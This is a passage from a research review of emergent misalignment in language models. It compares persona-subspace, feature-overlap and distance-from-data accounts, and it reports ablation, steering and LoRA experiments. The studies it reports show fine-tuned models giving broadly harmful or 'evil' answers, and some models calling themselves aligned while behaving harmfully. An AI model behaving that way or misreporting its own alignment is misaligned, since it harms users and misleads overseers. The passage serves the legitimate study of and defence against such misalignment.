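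3. Nadaf averaged the difference over the answer, collected such differences from several pairs of prompts, and kept the four directions that captured most of them. Together, these directions span a small subspace of the model's 5,120 dimensions.

Nadaf did this separately for four domains, including code and sport, and combined the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the domains' persona subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, which is 657 times the overlap expected of random subspaces. Random subspaces in 5,120 dimensions hardly overlap at all, so even a modest overlap would give a large ratio. Subspaces for formal and casual style overlapped even more across domains, by 0.801. The overlap between the persona and style subspaces is more informative. It was only 0.182, which suggests that the persona subspace mostly captures something other than style.

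Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations or added to them along it. Here are the effects on the share of misaligned answers:

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0%, down from 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Removed only while the fine-tuned model answers | falls by 36% | rises by 1.6% |
| Added to the untouched model | up to 45.4% | no misalignment |

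These results are the strongest support for the persona account. Nadaf fixed the subspace in advance, so nobody could have chosen it to fit the misalignment, and the matched controls rule out the possibility that removing or adding arbitrary directions would have had the same effect. The first intervention didn't simply break the model, because the model's answers became more coherent. Adding the subspace in increasing amounts gave 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% misaligned answers, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent.

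The fall to 0.0% has another possible explanation, though. The same intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, reducing its score from 0.902 to 0.000. If the model never learned to give bad advice, it had nothing to generalise from, and every account of emergent misalignment predicts that it would behave well, so the result can't favour one account over another. Since Nadaf found the subspace by contrasting reckless speakers with cautious ones, removing it may have stopped the model from learning recklessness. Nadaf acknowledges this problem and adds that the narrow and broad scores come from the same alignment grades, so they would tend to move together anyway.

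Removing the subspace only while the model answers avoids the problem, because the model has already learned its narrow behaviour by then. This reduced misalignment by about a third, a necessity of 0.36 by the earlier formula. The rest may depend on something outside the subspace, or the intervention may be weaker at that stage. The injection result shows that the subspace can make the model misbehave, but not that fine-tuning normally works through it.

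The study is a preprint by one author and covers one model with 14 billion parameters. The published misaligned models that Nadaf used had all been trained on bad advice. When Nadaf fine-tuned the same model on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% when the training data presented the code as being for a security course. So this model's answers didn't show the contrast that first suggested a persona. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction in the first training step, but it didn't appear in the finished models' answers.

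Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, ran a similar experiment in which the narrow behaviour survived. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while removing a persona direction from its activations, then tested the model without the removal. Of its coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% for a control trained with a random direction removed. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% for the control. Because misaligned answers fell proportionally more than insecure code, this is better evidence that the persona helps narrow training cause broader misalignment. But the effect is small, it comes from a single training run, and they took the direction from models that were already misaligned.

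### Where the shared direction fails

Much of the evidence for a shared direction comes from models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. In all three datasets a user asks for advice and the assistant replies in prose, so the shared direction might partly reflect this format. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this with Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo 3.1, an open model of similar size. One of their datasets has no harmful content, only odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but it also makes models misaligned. They rewrote this dataset and the medical one as short computer functions that return the same answers. The table gives the average similarity across layers between the resulting misalignment directions:

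| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

In Qwen, the direction for medical advice is more similar to the direction for recorder solos than to the direction for the same medical advice written as code. Format therefore affects the direction more than subject matter does. Format also affects how much misalignment the data causes. Across comparisons of the same content in both formats, Li and colleagues report an average drop in misalignment of 52.5% from the advice format to the code format.

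A low cosine between two directions is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, as with the two kinds of agreement in the work on sycophancy. The direction from a code-trained model might combine a persona signal with a difference between code and prose, which could lower the cosine even if other models share the persona signal. Li and colleagues therefore also used ablation. In Olmo fine-tuned on medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Ablating the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

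If the two directions were merely unrelated, ablating the insecure-code direction in the medical model should have changed little. The rise in misbehaviour suggests that something in that direction was holding it back. This is a single case with a low starting rate, and ablating random directions in the same layer would show how often such a rise occurs. Still, a developer who assumed that both models shared one direction, and ablated the insecure-code direction to repair the medical model, would have more than tripled its misbehaviour.

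Drake and Eberstadt found a related failure in Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating the medical model's direction reduced its misalignment from 21% to 10%, but ablating the direction from insecure code didn't reduce it. They also compared directions after whitening, which rescales the activations so that a few highly variable dimensions don't dominate the comparison. Whitening reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Across all six pairs of datasets, the similarities after whitening ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, while directions for insecure code from separate training runs had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona is a partly shared subspace in which each dataset has a largely separate direction.

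The two studies differ on which datasets are most alike. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the advice datasets resemble one another and insecure code differs from them. In Drake and Eberstadt's, insecure code and medical advice are the most similar pair. The difference may come from the models, the training methods or the whitening. Until someone repeats both comparisons on the same models, the claim that advice has one mechanism and code has another is no better supported than the claim that both share one.

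### How the training method matters

Most of these studies fine-tuned their models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each weight matrix:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, full fine-tuning can change about 26 million numbers. With LoRA of rank *r*, *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, so at rank 1 they contain only 10,240 numbers in total and can change *W* in only one direction.

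Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. After LoRA at rank 32, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. In a series of LoRA runs, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the model generally wrote more insecure code as the rank rose. LoRA moved the activations towards the persona direction, and full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it.

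They explain this by the capacity of the training method and how close the training task is to misalignment in general. A low-rank addition has too little room for a separate insecure-code skill, so it uses the persona, which also tends to produce insecure code. Full fine-tuning has room for the skill and can learn it without the persona. Bad medical advice is so close to general misbehaviour that a model learns both together, whatever the method. This would explain why full fine-tuning on medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned.

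The account doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o became misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code may be closer to misbehaviour in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they can't measure this. If researchers can adjust the distance to suit each model, the account will fit almost any result. Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of distance hardly separated the datasets. The slope of the training loss along the persona direction worked better, ranking four datasets correctly by misalignment. A random ordering would be right one time in 24, though, and they measured the slope after fine-tuning, so the result isn't yet a prediction.

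One of their experiments shows why the difference matters for prevention. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona throughout training. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, with increases in all three training runs. Steering along random directions never raised it. Drake and Eberstadt think that training pushed the model harder towards the persona to compensate for the steering. The persona therefore seems to be involved here too, but an intervention based on it made the model more misaligned.

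### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. They measure resemblance in the original model, before any fine-tuning, as

distance of prompt *x* = 1 − cos(*h*(*x*), *μ*)

where *h*(*x*) is the model's activation at the end of the prompt and *μ* is the average activation over the fine-tuning prompts. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they computed this distance for 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and had another model grade how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. Distance and evilness had an average Spearman correlation of −0.73. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and −1 would mean that every step further from the data brought less evil answers. For the original models, the average was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the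 fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues calculated the correlation of −0.73 from groups of prompts. They sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the evilness scores in groups of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the variation between prompts. If the correlation for individual prompts were only −0.25, distance would account for a sixteenth of the variation, leaving 15 parts of noise for each part of signal. Averaging 20 prompts at similar distances would cut the noise to 0.75 parts and give a correlation of −√(1 ÷ 1.75), or about −0.76. They also report the best layer for each combination, although the correlation was negative across many layers. Distance is therefore a good guide to where misbehaviour concentrates, but may poorly predict the evilness score for a single prompt.

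Part of the effect may also come from how open-ended the prompts are. A request for a poem leaves more room for an evil answer than a request for a translation, and open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the advice datasets. Open-endedness doesn't seem to explain the result for insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no strong link of this kind.

They argue that the pattern counts against a general evil persona, because a model that has become evil should be evil everywhere. To test this, they told unmodified models to act evil and measured the same correlation. On average it was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned versions of the same models, but it varied widely between models. In Gemma 3, the evil prompt gave a correlation of +0.69. In Olmo it gave −0.66, almost the same as the −0.65 after fine-tuning, so for that model the test can't distinguish a persona from whatever fine-tuning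 produces.

A persona could also produce the correlation with distance if fine-tuning makes the persona active only on prompts that resemble the training data. Distance would then describe when the model misbehaves, and the persona would describe how. However, adding random tokens to the end of a question or rewording it can change a fine-tuned model's answers a great deal, and distance hardly predicted these changes. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuned model's evilness scores predicted them better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but researchers can fit it only after the model has become misaligned.

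### Misaligned models that describe themselves as aligned

If fine-tuning installs one coherent character, that character's description of itself should fit its behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six datasets, then asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fit it better. Models trained on medical, financial or sports advice selected the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice selected the aligned one in every trial.

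The second group behaved about as badly as the first, except for the insecure-code model. Weckauff and colleagues took the most harmful of ten answers to each of 350 questions and counted how many of these were harmful. The share was 97% for the security-advice model, 92% for the legal-advice model and 65% for the insecure-code model, compared with 87–93% for the models that called themselves misaligned. When shown one of its own very harmful answers beside an invented alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own as the more likely only 14% of the time, compared with 99% for the finance model.

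This is evidence against a single persona that governs both what a model does and what it says about itself, but not evidence that the harmful behaviour itself has several mechanisms. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were almost perpendicular within each model, and that classifiers trained on one model's activations worked well on the others. The six models may share a mechanism for harmful answers and differ in whether fine-tuning also changed their self-description. Two of the datasets whose models called themselves aligned consist of advice, so the split in self-description isn't between advice and code.

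Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep personas apart. They asked fine-tuned models to answer questionnaires while playing various characters. Across four model families, models trained on harmful data gave more extreme answers than models trained on harmless data, and were less consistent when they answered the same question again as the same character. General ability didn't fall in the same way. A model with this damage might well contradict itself about whether it is aligned, but the damage could also accompany a shift to one bad persona.

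### Protective assistant features

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features in GPT-4o whose activation fell most. Many of the features that mattered respond to explanations, advice or answers to questions. The one whose activation fell most is most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Steering towards this feature brought every misaligned model's misalignment score below 1% without making its answers incoherent.

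Steering the original model away from the assistant features usually did little to make it misaligned, whereas steering with the toxic persona features could both cause misalignment and reduce it. OpenAI concludes that persona features drive misalignment and assistant features protect against it. If the two were opposite ends of one scale, steering away from the assistant features should have had the same effect as steering towards the toxic persona features.

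The two kinds of feature could still act through a shared downstream control, as different refusals seem to. Suppose a model answers in the voice of whichever persona is most active. Weakening the assistant persona would then change little in the original model, where no other persona is strong, but strengthening it in a misaligned model could let it outweigh a toxic persona. In Qwen, Nadaf's subspace partly overlaps with an assistant direction (cosine 0.565). Removing only the part that doesn't overlap still prevented all misalignment, which fits the idea that the toxic persona is more than the absence of the assistant.

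The direction from insecure code that made Olmo's medical model worse might contain protective features of this kind. Measuring how closely it aligns with known assistant features would be an easy way to test this.

### The feature-overlap account

Minegishi and colleagues proposed in 2026 that misalignment spreads because features overlap in activation space. A network represents many more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Strengthening one feature therefore strengthens others in proportion to their similarity to it. Steering along a direction likewise affects any refusal control that overlaps with it.

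Suppose bad medical advice uses a feature whose similarity to a toxic feature is 0.3, and insecure code uses one whose similarity is 0.05. Strengthening both by the same amount would raise the toxic feature six times as much for the medical advice. The proposal is based on the finding, summarised by Vetter and colleagues, that data with features close to toxic ones tends to cause more emergent misalignment.

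On the overlap account, misalignment spreads as a side effect of how the model stores features, and the model doesn't need to infer anything about the author. The toxic features can be the same ones that Wang and colleagues found, so steering along them doesn't decide between the two accounts. The security course is harder to explain by overlap alone, since the code is much the same with and without it. A defender of this account would have to show that mentioning the course moves the training data's features away from the toxic ones.

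A result from Vetter and colleagues creates difficulties for both accounts. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misalignment features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Activating the misalignment features is therefore not enough. The persona account could explain the difference, because a story about a villain may not change what the model infers about its own character in the way that a bad answer in the assistant's role does. But the distance account could explain it too, because question-and-answer data resembles the evaluation prompts more closely.

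### What each account predicts for a new dataset

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on spreadsheet formulas that quietly underpay workers. The formulas look like code, suggest a dishonest author and are unlike any of the datasets above. Here is what each account would lead us to expect:

| Account | What to measure before fine-tuning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | whether the formulas suggest a bad author | misbehaviour on many subjects, and little if the data presents the formulas as exercises for auditors |
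| Distance from the data | how close each test prompt is to the formulas | misbehaviour mainly on prompts about spreadsheets and pay |
| Feature overlap | how close the formulas' features are to toxic features | misbehaviour only if they are close, whatever the author's apparent motive |
| Distance and capacity | how far the task is from general misbehaviour, and the training method | for a distant task, misbehaviour after low-rank LoRA but not after full fine-tuning |

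Researchers couldn't learn much from a single dataset, because several accounts of it could be right at once. If the formulas suggest a bad author and also activate features close to toxic ones, widespread misbehaviour would fit both the persona and the overlap accounts. Researchers would need datasets for which the accounts predict different results.

### A comparison that would separate them

Researchers could build eight datasets, one for each combination of three choices: whether the content is advice or formulas, whether the prompts give an innocent reason for the bad answers, and whether the data's features are close to toxic features or far from them. All eight would need the same amount of text. Researchers would also have to check that adding the innocent reason doesn't change the features much, for example by comparing its effect with that of an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

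The test prompts should come in both formats too. Existing tests are mostly questions in ordinary prose, so advice may have caused more misalignment than code only because it resembles the test. The distance account predicts that models trained on advice will misbehave more on prose questions, and models trained on formulas more on spreadsheet requests. The persona account predicts that removing the innocent reason will increase misbehaviour in both formats. The feature-overlap account predicts that data close to toxic features will cause more misbehaviour even when the prompts give an innocent reason.

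These results would show which properties of the data matter, but not whether the fine-tuned models share a mechanism. To test this, researchers could extract a persona subspace from the model before fine-tuning, as Nadaf did, and remove it from each fine-tuned model while it answers. The models will already have learned their narrow behaviour, so researchers can check whether it survives the removal. The random control subspaces should account for as much of the activations as the persona subspace does, which Nadaf's control was not designed to ensure. Researchers could also ablate each model's misalignment direction from the other seven models.

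The case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger if removing the persona subspace cut misbehaviour by a similar share in all eight models and left the narrow behaviour intact. If each direction worked only on models trained in the same format, the claim would have to narrow to one mechanism per format. If the wrong direction often made models worse, as it did in Olmo, developers would have to test any repair on each fine-tuned model.

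The experiment would need many more test questions than the usual eight. Reliably distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 independent answers per condition, and 50 answers to the same question are far from independent. The experiment would also need several training runs per dataset, both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and more than one model family, since many existing results come from Qwen2.5.
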